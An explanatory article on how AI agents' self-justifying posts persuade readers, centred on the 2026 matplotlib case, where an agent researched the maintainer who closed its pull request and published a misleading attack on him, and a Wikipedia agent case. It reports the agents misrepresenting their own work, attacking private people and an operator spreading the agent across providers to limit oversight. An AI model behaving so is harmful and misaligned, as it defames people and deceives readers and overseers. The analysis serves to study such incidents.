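# Why an AI agent's self-justifying narrative persuades readers and how corrections fare against it

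## What happened when an AI agent published its own account of a dispute?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that takes actions by itself, such as submitting code to a software project or publishing a web page. The person or organisation that sets up and runs an agent is its operator. In early 2026, at least two agents published their own side of a dispute with people who had rejected their work. Each produced a self-justifying narrative, an account in which one party to a dispute presents its own conduct as right and explains the other's by bad motives. Like people, an agent can write such an account about a named private person, and it can do so within hours of the quarrel. Some readers will believe it. It is much harder than the early coverage suggested to establish how many do, and how many change their minds once the other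 side answers.

The best documented case concerns matplotlib, a free charting library for the programming language Python that has about 130 million downloads a month. Matplotlib is open source, so anyone can read its code and propose a change, called a pull request. A maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, decides whether to accept or close the request.

### The matplotlib case

On 10 or 11 February 2026 (reports differ by a day, probably because of time zones), an agent using the name MJ Rathbun opened a pull request in matplotlib's GitHub repository. The request replaced one operation with a faster equivalent in three files, and the agent reported that this cut the operation's running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request and briefly explained that the agent's website identified it as an AI agent and that the project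 intended this task for human contributors.

Shambaugh considered the closure routine. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) recounts that matplotlib was receiving a surge of poor contributions written with AI tools, and that its maintainers had begun to require a human in the loop who could show that they understood the code. The task was a "good first issue", a small job that maintainers deliberately leave undone so that newcomers can learn on it. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), which compares AI policies in open-source projects, quotes a stricter clause from matplotlib's contributing guide that forbids outside bots and agents from opening pull requests or posting comments at all. Matplotlib's policy was the only one in the comparison with an explicit ban of this kind, and the only one that maintainers enforced against Rathbun, although the agent also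 submitted code to other projects.

The agent logged what it did next in a post dated 11 February, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). According to the log, it looked up Shambaugh's past contributions, found that he had done similar performance work, wrote a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity, published it, and linked to it in a comment on the closed pull request. The first link was broken, so the agent deleted the comment and posted it again. Under "next steps" it planned to monitor whether Shambaugh responded. A log that a language model writes about itself can contain errors, but this one matches the pull request, the blog post and the comment, which were all public.

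Shambaugh replied on the pull request, where he explained the policy and wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct. The agent then posted an apology, but the original post stayed online. Shambaugh spent hours writing what he later called a counter-narrative and published it on his blog on 12 February. By then the agent's version had been up for more than a day, and the only answer to it was in the comments on the pull request, which readers had to click through to find. The developer Simon Willison (2026) noted the same day that the agent had apologised and was still working on a whole set of other projects.

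Shambaugh then reconstructed Rathbun's activity from GitHub's public data, using a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had sent him. Rathbun had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack about 8 hours in. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, about six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive soon afterwards.

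### Did the agent act alone?

Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a user's own computer and accounts. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), OpenClaw works with models from any provider and keeps all its data on the user's machine, with no central server. It can also use a timer to prompt an agent to act. Agents with accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, visited it about every four hours to browse, post and comment. An OpenClaw agent can therefore run for days unsupervised, and the only full record of who told it what is on its operator's computer. Rathbun's operator has not released that record, so the argument over the agent's autonomy has never been settled.

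In the statement, which Shambaugh reproduces, the operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software with little help. The operator had told the agent to check GitHub for mentions, open pull requests, reply to comments, and blog about its work, and had switched it between models from several companies so that no one company saw everything it did. The operator's day-to-day messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published, and recalled responding to the criticism that followed only by telling the agent to act more professionally. (One line of the reproduced statement says the operator did tell the agent what to say but, judging from the context,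 a "not" is missing.) The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology, which begins "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

The operator also published the agent's "soul" document, a plain-text file that OpenClaw uses to set an agent's personality and that the agent may edit. Rathbun's file described the agent as a programming god and told it to hold strong opinions, stand its ground when it was right, support free speech and not be an asshole. The file contained no order to attack anyone and none of the tricks people use to get a model past its safety training.

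Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human posed as an AI. In the first case, he left open whether the operator had written a combative personality file or the agent had gradually made the file combative by editing it. Some lines in the file have human spelling mistakes, and others read like a model's prose.

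These odds are one careful person's judgement, and the evidence is stronger against a person posing as the agent than against a person telling it to attack. The account was regularly active through three nights and published long posts in quick succession, and its posts read like a language model's, all of which suggests that software was running it. Shambaugh also noticed that the operator's statement used curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts used straight ones. But an operator who sent one short message in the eighth hour, telling the agent to hit back, would have left the same public trace. The main evidence against that possibility is the operator's word, and the operator had good reason to play down their part. Shambaugh lists this among the grounds for doubt, along with the operator's anonymity, the six days of silence and the publicity that OpenClaw was then attracting. The agent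 later apologised and attacked nobody else, which is weak evidence that the operator didn't order the attack, since it would be odd behaviour if the aim was to provoke.

Metodo Viral's *Autonomous Agents and Online Harassment in the AI Era* adds that the statement appears genuine, because whoever posted it had access to the agent's GitHub account, and that its author did not respond to *MIT Technology Review*. Access to the account shows who was speaking, but not whether what they said was true.

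Sceptics thought the story was overblown from the start. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* cited an earlier entry on Rathbun's blog, a template with blanks for the day's topic and key insight, as a sign that someone had told the agent to write excitable posts about everything it did. On that reading, a careless person is responsible, and talk of a malevolent machine mostly benefits the companies that sell protection from one. The article does not mention the operator's statement, which partly supports its guess. The operator did tell the agent to blog often, but denied telling it to attack. The hardest objection to answer came from Daniel Feenberg, who commented under the security writer Bruce Schneier's post *Malicious AI* (2026) that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. Another commenter accepted that the agent had written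 the post but thought "hit piece" was too strong a term for some speculation about a maintainer's motives.

Whether the agent wrote the post on its own or at a person's request matters a good deal for assigning blame and for guessing how often this will happen again. It matters less for persuasion, because someone who followed a link to the agent's blog in February 2026 read the same words either way.

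### A quarter of the comments

In a follow-up post a few days after the attack, Shambaugh judged that the agent's post had worked. He wrote that about a quarter of the comments he had seen across the internet sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog rather than where people had read his own post or the full GitHub discussion. He did not think these readers were foolish, because the agent's post was well made and emotionally compelling, and nobody has time to check every claim they read.

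Shambaugh's report that a quarter of the comments he had seen favoured the agent is the closest the case comes to measuring persuasion, but retellings soon overstated it. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* changed it to a quarter of online commenters. Under Shambaugh's own post, a comment signed by another OpenClaw agent called it "the 25% persuasion rate". He had claimed neither. One person can leave many comments, no one sees all the comments on a story this size, and a comment that favours the agent does not show that the agent's post changed the commenter's mind. Some of the comments may not have come from people, as that signature suggests.

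Shambaugh also had a stake in the figure. He was the target of the attack, and a high figure supported his argument that such attacks are dangerous. His estimate could be off in either direction. A person under attack may remember hostile comments best, which would raise the estimate, or may spend more time among sympathetic people, which would lower it. He drew no sample and did not define what counted as siding with the agent, and the definition could change the result considerably. For example, he felt obliged to explain why he had not simply merged the code if it was good, but a reader could ask that and still think the agent's post was a disgrace.

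Readers also chose what to read, so their views may not show the effect of which account they read first. Someone who shares the agent's post without the rest of the story may already think that projects should judge code regardless of who wrote it, and may share the post among people who agree. Those readers would have sided with the agent whichever account they read first. At least one person who commented under Shambaugh's post, directly below his explanation, still considered the agent a victim.

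The overall share of commenters who sided with the agent doesn't tell us its persuasive advantage, meaning how much more readers side with it after reading its account alone than after reading both sides. Suppose the overall share was 25%, with half of the comments from people who had read only the agent's post and half from people who had read both sides. If nobody in the second group sided with the agent, then 50% of the first group did, and the advantage is 50 percentage points. If 20% of the second group did, then 30% of the first group did, and the advantage is 10 points. If both shares are 25%, there is no advantage. Shambaugh's remark about direct links makes the last possibility less likely but doesn't help us decide between the other two, and nobody knows how the comments really divided.

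The only other figures come from Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)*, an online timeline last updated on 13 February, which reports that the agent's comment on the pull request drew 7 thumbs up and 245 thumbs down. That is under 3% approval in the one place where the maintainers' reasons appeared on the same page, which fits Shambaugh's impression that the agent did worse where readers had the full exchange. But this support is weak, because the people who vote in a GitHub discussion are mostly developers, many of whom have reviewed bad code without pay, and they were reacting to a short, rude comment as well as to the post behind it.

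A controlled comparison would not be difficult to design. Researchers would recruit people who had not heard of the dispute, ask what they thought of AI contributions to software, then randomly assign them to read the agent's post, Shambaugh's reply, or both, with half of the last group reading the reply first. Another group would read only a neutral summary, to show how many people lean towards the agent before reading either side's argument. Everyone would then answer the same questions about who had behaved fairly, which factual claims were true and what they thought of Shambaugh, and again some weeks later. Putting a human byline on the agent's post for some readers would separate the effect of the text from the effect of its apparent author.

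The experiment would need only about 290 readers in each group to distinguish 30% from 20% at the usual thresholds (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). It would also need to cover several disputes, since the result for one post might depend on that post's particular arguments. It would need fictional names to avoid spreading the accusations against a real person further. Neither Shambaugh's posts nor the press coverage of them reports such a test.

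### Other cases

A second agent published its side of a quarrel a month later. In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia and creating articles on AI safety and forecasting. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest account of the dispute, traces it through Wikipedia's own records. On 6 March, volunteers flagged the writing as machine-generated. The account replied that it was an AI agent built with Anthropic's model Claude and OpenClaw, and an editor blocked it because Wikipedia forbids using AI to write new articles from scratch. Another editor had posted a string of characters that makes Claude stop responding, which silenced the agent for some days. When the blocking editor later asked what the agent had been for, it returned, answered at length and named its supposed operator. An editor posted the string again, but it had no effect. The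 agent then filed a conduct complaint against that editor, and lost the right to edit even its own discussion page.

The agent then published a post titled "The Interrogation" on a blog hosted on GitHub. The post conceded that the block was fair, portrayed the editors who had questioned the agent as hostile, and left out the conduct complaint. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent's objection that editors had "interrogated" it about "whether I was real enough" to have chosen its own topics. The omission makes the account one-sided, meaning it gives only one party's facts and arguments, whether or not each statement in it is true.

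People also doubted that this agent was acting autonomously. It had an identifiable operator, a technology executive. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* reports that he told 404 Media he had set it loose because Wikipedia lacked important material. According to The Wikipedian, an editor found signs in the agent's public code that the operator had changed it between the two uses of the stop string, so a person was plainly involved at some points. Tom's Guide's *'I'm being censored'* said this was not quite a case of an AI arguing for itself, and some Wikipedia editors wondered whether there was a bot at all. The Wikipedia case shows that the matplotlib post was not unique, but it adds no evidence on whether such posts persuade, because none of these reports estimates, even informally, how readers divided.

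There are no other well-sourced examples beyond these two. Wikipedia editors reported another suspected agent on 19 March, but the account stopped when challenged and published no version of events. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) counted 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which AI systems showed signs of covertly pursuing goals their users had not set, or behaved in related ways. Those incidents come from conversations people shared on X and range from ignored instructions to lies told to users, a far wider category than agents that publish their side of a dispute. In November 2026 the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) asked on Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment, and linked to only one, Shambaugh's, which was by then nine months old.

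Even the better case has few independent sources. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, the entry for the matplotlib affair in a public register of harms involving AI, uses "allegedly" in stating the central claim and lists six reports. Shambaugh wrote four of them. The fifth is *Ars Technica*'s notice retracting its own article, in which an AI tool had invented quotations from him. The sixth, from *The Register*, is the only remaining news story. The estimate of how readers reacted depends on Shambaugh's word, but the core events do not, because the agent's posts and the pull request were public.

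The count of two cases in a year may also reflect which disputes get noticed more than how often they happen. Both agents said they were AIs, and both quarrelled with volunteer communities that keep public records of nearly everything, so outsiders could compare each agent's story with the log. An agent that hid its nature, or quarrelled with someone who had no such records and no blog, would probably have gone unnoticed.

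## How was the agent's account built, and what did it leave out?

The agent titled its attack "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and much of it was true. Shambaugh did close the pull request on the grounds that an AI agent had submitted it, he raised no technical objection, and he had done similar work himself. The agent mixed these facts with others that mislead without context, a few doubtful details, and guesses about Shambaugh's feelings that it presented as fact. A reader who checked only the message closing the pull request would have found it quoted accurately and might reasonably have trusted the rest.

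### True statements without their context

The agent began by insisting that Shambaugh had closed the pull request for some reason other than errors, breakage or bad code. That describes the closure fairly, but an earlier version of the same pull request had broken something. *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a post dated the day before the attack, describes how the agent wrote a script to replace all 52 uses of the function column_stack, across 20 files, and submitted the result without testing it first. The change failed Matplotlib's automated checks almost immediately.

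The agent's replacement for column_stack failed on a table of 19 rows and 3 columns and a separate list of 19 numbers. column_stack attaches the list as a fourth column, but the replacement tried to attach it as an extra row, which has room for only three numbers. The agent then cut the change back to 9 replacements in 4 files, which passed. It concluded that mechanical replacements are dangerous and that even simple-sounding optimisations need careful understanding. A day later, in the log "Two Hours of War", the agent left out the failed version and argued that "math doesn't care who wrote it".

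That log also quotes Shambaugh's statement that the issue was "intended for human contributors". The quotation is accurate but incomplete. Fuqua recounts in *The Agentic Smack-Down* that Shambaugh had also pointed to the discussion under the original issue, where anyone could read why. Without that pointer, a decision about one task looks like a refusal to deal with AI agents at all, and the agent claimed in the attack that Shambaugh had decided AI agents were not welcome.

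Whether that broader claim was wrong depends on when Matplotlib banned agents, which nobody has established. A November 2025 copy of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* let people use AI tools if they fully understood the resulting changes, and contained no explicit ban on agents. The ban existed by 23 February 2026, when Golin (2026) proposed that NuttX, an operating system for small devices, adopt Matplotlib's policy almost word for word. The text he copied included the ban. If Matplotlib added the ban before the agent arrived, agents really were unwelcome, but the project had decided so and Shambaugh was only applying the rule. If Matplotlib added it afterwards, perhaps because of the agent, then the agent had turned a decision about one issue into a general one.

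The agent also accused Shambaugh of hiding other bots' comments, and called this a sign of panic. Matplotlib had told people since at least November not to post language model output as comments, because such comments "tend to be formulaic and low content", so hiding them would have been routine moderation.

### What the agent left out

The most important omission from "Two Hours of War" is that the task was a "good first issue", reserved for newcomers. The agent knew about the label, because in its 10 February post it planned to look for more such tasks "to build experience with open-source workflows". A reader of the log would think that matplotlib had rejected code it needed, when the project could have had the code at any time.

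Shambaugh had found the improvement himself. He wrote up the issue, described the solution and ran the benchmarks, which took him longer than making the change would have. The agent didn't mention any of this or the project's human-in-the-loop rule. Either would have given readers an explanation for the closure other than Shambaugh's ego.

After further discussion, the maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine to justify merging the change, whoever submitted it. The agent couldn't have known this when it wrote its post on 11 February. But the post stayed online, and people who found it afterwards still read that prejudice had deprived matplotlib of a useful improvement.

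A commenter named John, writing under Shambaugh's post, thought this made the maintainers look worse. If the code would never have been merged, a human beginner who took the task would have wasted their time too, and a rejection on technical grounds would have avoided the quarrel. Another commenter replied that a submission can fail for two reasons, and that a human would at least have learned something from the feedback. John has a point about the sequence of events, because the technical judgement came after the closure and so can't have been a reason for it. The agent's complaint that nobody had reviewed its code therefore still stands, but the judgement does undermine the suggestion that matplotlib lost something valuable.

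### The numbers

The agent's strongest-looking evidence was Rathbun's comparison, "his 25% speedup merged, my 36% speedup closed". Both percentages are easy to misread. The benchmark behind the 36% covered one case where the software first has to stretch one input to match the other (called broadcasting) and one where it doesn't. A forum user, nimble, listed the times in microseconds (millionths of a second).

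| Situation | Before | After | Saved per call | Less time | More speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without broadcasting | 20.63 | 13.18 | 7.45 | 36% | 57% |
| With broadcasting | 36.47 | 27.67 | 8.80 | 24% | 32% |

The agent's 36% is the reduction in time (7.45 divided by 20.63). Speed is the number of calls completed in a given period, and it rose by 57% (20.63 divided by 13.18 is 1.57). The agent understated the result by calling the 36% a "speedup", which looks more like carelessness than exaggeration.

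The agent was even less careful about whose result the 36% was. "Two Hours of War" lists it under the heading "What I did", but nimble noticed that the figures came from the original issue, which Shambaugh had written and benchmarked. The pull request's description, as nimble reproduces it, credited that issue, but the agent dropped the credit when it wrote about its grievance. So the famous comparison sets one of Shambaugh's measurements against another. It also uses the better of the two situations. In the other, the saving was 24%, slightly below the 25% the agent held against him.

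Percentages from different functions don't tell us which change was more useful anyway. Suppose one function takes up 1% of the time needed to draw a chart and another takes up 20%. Cutting the first by 36% makes the chart appear 0.36% sooner, while cutting the second by 25% makes it appear 5% sooner. The agent gave no such shares for either function. At 7.45 microseconds a call, a program would have to perform the operation about 134,000 times to save one second. (Retellings garbled this as well. Fuqua puts the saving at "maybe 25 microseconds per call", about three times what the benchmark found.)

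Even if the agent's change had been the better one, the comparison wouldn't show hypocrisy. A hypocrite breaks the rule he enforces on others, and this rule concerned who should do a task set aside for beginners, not the size of the gain. To support the charge, the agent would have needed to show that Shambaugh had taken such a task himself or let another experienced contributor take one. What we know suggests otherwise, since he had found this improvement, could have made it quickly, and left it for someone else.

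The agent's research was unlikely to find evidence of whether Shambaugh treated contributors unequally. The commands it listed in "Two Hours of War" retrieve his profile, the issues and pull requests he had written, and the details of the agent's own pull request. None retrieves the pull requests he had reviewed, where any unequal treatment would appear. The seven or more merged pull requests it found show that Shambaugh does performance work, but not whether he treats other people's performance work unfairly. The agent labelled the first commands "Research the target" and filed the resulting post under "Counterattack".

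Other details are less reliable. The agent reported changing three files, both in the log and in the pull request, but nimble counted four. Shambaugh complained more generally that the agent had "presented hallucinated details as truth". Mistakes like the file count would matter to a reviewer deciding whether to trust the code, but they do little to make the story persuasive compared with the claims about motive, which do far more.

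### Motives told as events

In the passage that Shambaugh reproduces, the agent introduced its theory of his motives with "Here's what I think actually happened" but then stated the theory as fact. It wrote that the pull request "threatened him" and made him wonder what he was worth if a machine could optimise code. It put this supposed worry in quotation marks, as if Shambaugh had said it aloud. It also wrote that he "lashed out" and tried to protect "his little fiefdom". The later "Two Hours of War", dated the same day, left out "I think" and listed ego and insecurity as key arguments alongside the claim about code quality.

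No record can prove that Shambaugh did not feel threatened. But a maintainer who felt threatened would have closed the pull request, and so would one calmly applying a rule, so the closure is not evidence for either explanation. The agent treated a fact that was merely consistent with its theory as evidence for it. People often do this in quarrels, and readers find it hard to notice because the true statement "he closed my pull request" appears right beside the agent's explanation of why he closed it.

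The agent's guess that Shambaugh was insecure is also difficult to answer. He could correct a file count by linking to the files, but he had only his own word that he wasn't insecure, and an insecure person would deny it too.

### Should projects judge code on its merits?

Along with its personal attack, the agent made an argument that deserves an answer, which Fuqua quotes as "Judge the code, not the coder." Open-source projects have long prided themselves on accepting good work from strangers, whatever their credentials. The agent's final code passed the automated checks, and Fuqua thought it was competently presented. Nobody had found a fault in it when Shambaugh closed the request. Most developers would object if a project rejected a person's working code because of who that person was, and the agent invited them to extend the same principle to software.

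The agent also left out a practical version of the argument. The maintainers had identified it only because its website disclosed that it was an AI agent. Excluding agents that disclose this may lead operators to hide it. Fuqua expects most future agents to arrive unlabeled, with plausible histories that make them hard to detect.

The maintainers' best reply is that the merit of the code was beside the point for this particular task. They had given up an easy improvement in exchange for a chance to teach someone, much as a teacher sets an exercise without needing the answer. Shambaugh described that effort as "wasted on ephemeral AI agents". Matplotlib isn't alone in thinking so. silx's *Policy on generative AI*, from another scientific Python project, forbids AI on issues tagged as easy, for the same reason and with the same word, "wasted". (The policy may have been written after the dispute,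 so it shows that others share the view, not that the agent should have known it.)

This reply covers only beginners' tasks. For ordinary ones, the maintainers argued that agents change the balance between generating code and reviewing it, an argument Fuqua attributes to Hoffmann, a core member of the project. An agent can produce pull requests almost without limit, while a handful of volunteers have to read each one. A project can't judge the merit of every submission without spending the time it is trying to save, so it has to use a quicker test, such as asking for a human who understands the change. Fuqua adds that somebody must answer questions about the code and repair it if it breaks months later, and there is no assurance that an autonomous agent will be around to do so.

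The argument about reviewing effort is weaker than the argument about teaching, because it depends on how good the agents are and how much of the reviewing people must do themselves. Shambaugh conceded this on the pull request, writing that the trade-offs would change as AI became more reliable and that the policy would adapt. A reasonable person could still think that Matplotlib should have welcomed agents on ordinary tasks, or at least stated its rule more plainly. In the November guide, the words "any contributions are welcome" came before the introduction of the good first issues. By June 2026 the maintainers had added a statement to Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* that they would close AI-generated pull requests for these issues. The later version would be much harder for an agent or its operator to misunderstand.

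The agent had a respectable argument against a policy, but it published a case against Shambaugh himself, and the policy argument made the personal claims more credible. A reader who already believed that projects should judge code on its merits could agree with that principle and go on to accept the claims about Shambaugh, although the principle, even if correct, gives no reason to think he was insecure.

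### Why a story persuades

The agent presented its objections as a story rather than a list, with a wronged newcomer, a jealous gatekeeper and a fight for justice. Psychologists have studied how stories affect people's judgement, most famously in research on juries.

In the 1980s, Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors arrange the evidence into a story of causes and effects, rather than weighing each item separately and adding up the results. Under this "story model", jurors fill gaps in the story with what they know about how people behave. They then learn which verdicts are available and choose the one that best matches their story. They are more confident when the story accounts for most of the evidence, is coherent and has no plausible alternative. Pennington and Hastie interviewed people who had watched a filmed murder trial and found that those who reached different verdicts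 had built different stories from the same testimony.

This left open whether the stories produced the verdicts or people made up the stories afterwards to justify the verdicts. To test this, *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1988) had 130 students listen to a recorded summary of a trial in which a man had stabbed another to death after a quarrel and claimed self-defence. The summary had 100 sentences, half for the prosecution and half for the defence. Everyone heard the same evidence, but the order varied. Each side's sentences came either in story order, following the events, or in witness order, following the testimony in court, where each witness knows only fragments. The students then chose between guilty of murder and not guilty.

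| Share choosing guilty | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

When only the prosecution's evidence formed an easy story, 78% of the students convicted, compared with 31% when only the defence's did. The facts were the same in both cases, so reordering the sentences changed the conviction rate by 47 percentage points. With roughly 32 students in each group, chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that wide. When both sides' evidence had the same kind of order, the conviction rates were close, at 59% and 63%, so the advantage came from having an easy story when the other side did not.

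The model helps to explain why the agent's guesses about motive mattered so much. According to Pennington and Hastie, a complete story about human action needs an initiating event, a state of mind, a goal, an action and a result. The public record of the pull request supplied the event, the action and the result. In his brief closing message, Shambaugh said little about what he was trying to achieve, and readers had to click through to find his reasons. The agent filled the gap by attributing to him a fear of being replaced and a wish to protect his position. Without those motives, its account would hardly have been a story, because it would have described only a closed pull request.

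His first reply, on the pull request, was closer to witness order. He listed considerations a project has to balance, such as the burden of review, trust and the health of the community, and explained where to find the rules. The reply was sensible, but readers had to piece together the sequence of events themselves. In his 12 February blog post, he told the events in order, with himself as the target. If the jury result carries over, that post should have done more than the first reply to offset the agent's story.

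This finding may not fully apply to the agent's account. The students were mock jurors who heard evidence from both sides of one case and never deliberated. Someone who followed a link to the agent's blog had only one side, and people tend to make too little allowance for what is missing. The comments on GitHub didn't follow the pattern either. The agent's story was set against a list of policies there, and the list was much more popular, at least among the developers who voted. They already knew how code review works, and probably had a story of their own about unwanted AI contributions.

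A second line of research looks at absorption, or being so caught up in a story that one stops paying attention to anything else. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) gave students a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl in a shopping centre. Readers who reported being more absorbed agreed more with beliefs the story implied, for example that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. They also circled less when asked to mark anything that rang false. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference.

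The last two findings are relevant to the agent's post because an absorbed reader would be less likely to stop at "It threatened him" and ask how the agent could know. But Green and Brock's main evidence is correlational. People who already distrusted psychiatric patients may have found the story more absorbing, and people who resent gatekeepers may likewise have been more easily drawn into the agent's story.

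*Meta-Analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives* (Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard, 2016) pooled experiments and found modest correlations between reading a story and holding the beliefs (0.17) and attitudes (0.19) it favoured. A correlation of 0.17 means that if we pick one person who read the story and one who didn't, the reader will be more favourable about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

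Those figures compare a story with no story, so they don't show that stories persuade better than facts. Traci Freling and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts*, a meta-analysis of experiments that tested anecdotes against statistics. Statistics were more persuasive when people had little emotional stake in the subject. Anecdotes were more persuasive when the stakes felt high, as with a severe threat or a risk to one's own health. Few readers would have an emotional stake in a saving of 7.45 microseconds, but the agent turned it into a story about discrimination, which a developer whose work had once been rejected without a proper hearing might take personally.

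## Why does the side a reader meets first have an advantage?

Someone who followed a link to the agent's blog read a complaint about Shambaugh before reading anything by him. An account's first-exposure advantage is the extra agreement it gains because readers meet it before the other side's. Three different effects can produce this advantage, though people usually attribute it to the power of first impressions. In an order effect, a message has more influence because it came first, even with readers who go on to read the reply. In a framing effect, readers take their idea of what the dispute is about from the first message and judge the reply by how well it addresses that subject. In one-sidedness, readers have only one party's case and make too little allowance for what is missing.

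The experiments suggest that the first side has an advantage mainly because readers have seen only that side, though none tested an account written by an AI agent. If so, showing readers the other side should remove most of the advantage. If order or framing is the main cause instead, part of the advantage will remain after they read the reply.

### Readers who know they have half the story

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students short descriptions of six legal disputes. In one, a union representative named Thornton usually talked to employees on the floor of a drugstore. The manager told him to use a back room instead, invoking a rule in the union contract that the store had never enforced before. Thornton refused, and the manager had him arrested for trespassing. Thornton's side argued that the store had changed its practice to intimidate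 him, and the store's side argued that the contract gave it the right to enforce the rule. As in the matplotlib dispute, the party subject to an existing rule suspected the motives of whoever applied it.

All the students read a neutral summary of the facts. Some then read one side's arguments and others read both sides', but the arguments added no new facts. The experimenters repeatedly told the students who read one side that they were getting only one. Every student then predicted how many of 20 people who had read both sides ruled for the plaintiff. The average prediction was 12.3 votes among students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments, 9.5 among those who had read only the defendant's, and 11.3 among those who had read both. The gap between the one-sided groups was 2.8 votes. It was 4.9 in another experiment, where 203 students watched actors argue two of the cases on film for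 nearly four minutes a side.

People who read only one side were also slightly more confident, although their predictions were no more accurate. When asked for a range they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes, they gave one about 10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1 for people who had read both sides. Brenner and colleagues suggest that people judge how sure to be by how well the information fits together, and one party's case fits together better than two opposing ones.

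The effect was large in cases where people who had read both sides split almost evenly, and small where they nearly all agreed. A one-sided account therefore gains most when both parties have a plausible case. That was probably true in this dispute, since the agent argued that projects should judge code on its merits.

In the last experiment, 149 students read one side of two disputes. Before making their prediction, half of them answered an extra question about whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than those they had just read. The gap between the predictions of the plaintiff's readers and the defendant's readers was 7.1 votes out of 20 without the question and 2.7 with it, a reduction of about 60%. The students who answered expected the other side's arguments to be only slightly weaker, so contempt for the other side can't explain the bias. Without the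 question, students hadn't been thinking about the other side. Two cases and one group of psychology students are thin support for a general remedy, but the reduction is large enough to take seriously.

### Readers who don't know

The students in those experiments were guessing other people's verdicts, which may differ from what they thought themselves. In *The illusion of information adequacy* (2024), Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher asked 1,261 Americans for their own decision and didn't hint that any information was missing. The participants read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another or stay separate and hope for rain. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and either the three arguments for merging or the three for staying separate.

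In the control group, 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of people who had read only the case for merging and about 23% of those who had read only the case against. These differences from the control group, 33 and 32 percentage points, are close to a direct measurement of persuasive advantage.

People given half the arguments rated their information as just as adequate as the control group did and felt just as competent to decide. They were also more confident, at 71 on a 0-to-100 scale compared with 65 in the control group. Gehlbach and colleagues call this the illusion of information adequacy, in which people assume they have enough information because they seldom ask what they might be missing.

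The paper raises the objection that this finding is obvious, since nobody had told the participants that other arguments existed. The measure of adequacy also made high scores easier to get, because it combined ratings of whether the information was sufficient with ratings of whether it was relevant, important, believable and trustworthy. An article can have those last four qualities while leaving out half the arguments. But participants gave similar answers when asked more narrowly whether they understood enough of the key details.

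Some of the one-sided readers then read a second article with the missing arguments. Gehlbach and colleagues had expected them to keep their first recommendation, and about two-thirds did (64% of those who began with the case for merging and 68% of the others). Yet overall, their final choices matched the control group's. These two results are compatible. If everyone who switched had originally agreed with their first article, support for merging would fall from 88% to 52% in one group and rise from 23% to 55% in the other, which puts both within a few points of the control group. Most people who kept their first answer would have given the same answer after reading all the arguments, so keeping it isn't evidence that first impressions last.

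The school was fictional, so nobody had a prior opinion about it. Gehlbach and colleagues contrast their result with a 1979 experiment on capital punishment, in which people with strong views kept them after reading evidence on both sides. Many developers have strong views about AI-written code, so they may be harder to persuade in either direction.

Readers of the agent's blog were somewhere between the two sets of participants. The post was plainly one party's complaint, so they could have known that another side existed, but they couldn't learn from the post what that side would say. The results from the legal disputes suggest that knowing another side existed would not have been enough to protect them.

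### How far should a one-sided account move a reader?

A simple calculation shows roughly how large the mistake can be. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the agent's complaint is fair. The post makes three arguments, and the reader thinks each is twice as likely to appear if the complaint is fair as if it isn't. Each argument doubles the odds, so after all three they are 8 to 1, a probability of 8/9, or about 89%.

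That would be correct if a neutral person had drawn three facts from the record at random. But someone writing a complaint looks for arguments to support it, and a motivated writer usually finds some. The reader should ask how likely this writer was to find such an argument if the complaint is fair, and how likely if it isn't. Say the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8. Each argument then multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Three of them bring the odds to 1.125³, about 1.42 to 1, or a probability of 59%. Every statement in the post may be true, but a reader who forgets how the writer chose the arguments ends up 30 percentage points too sure.

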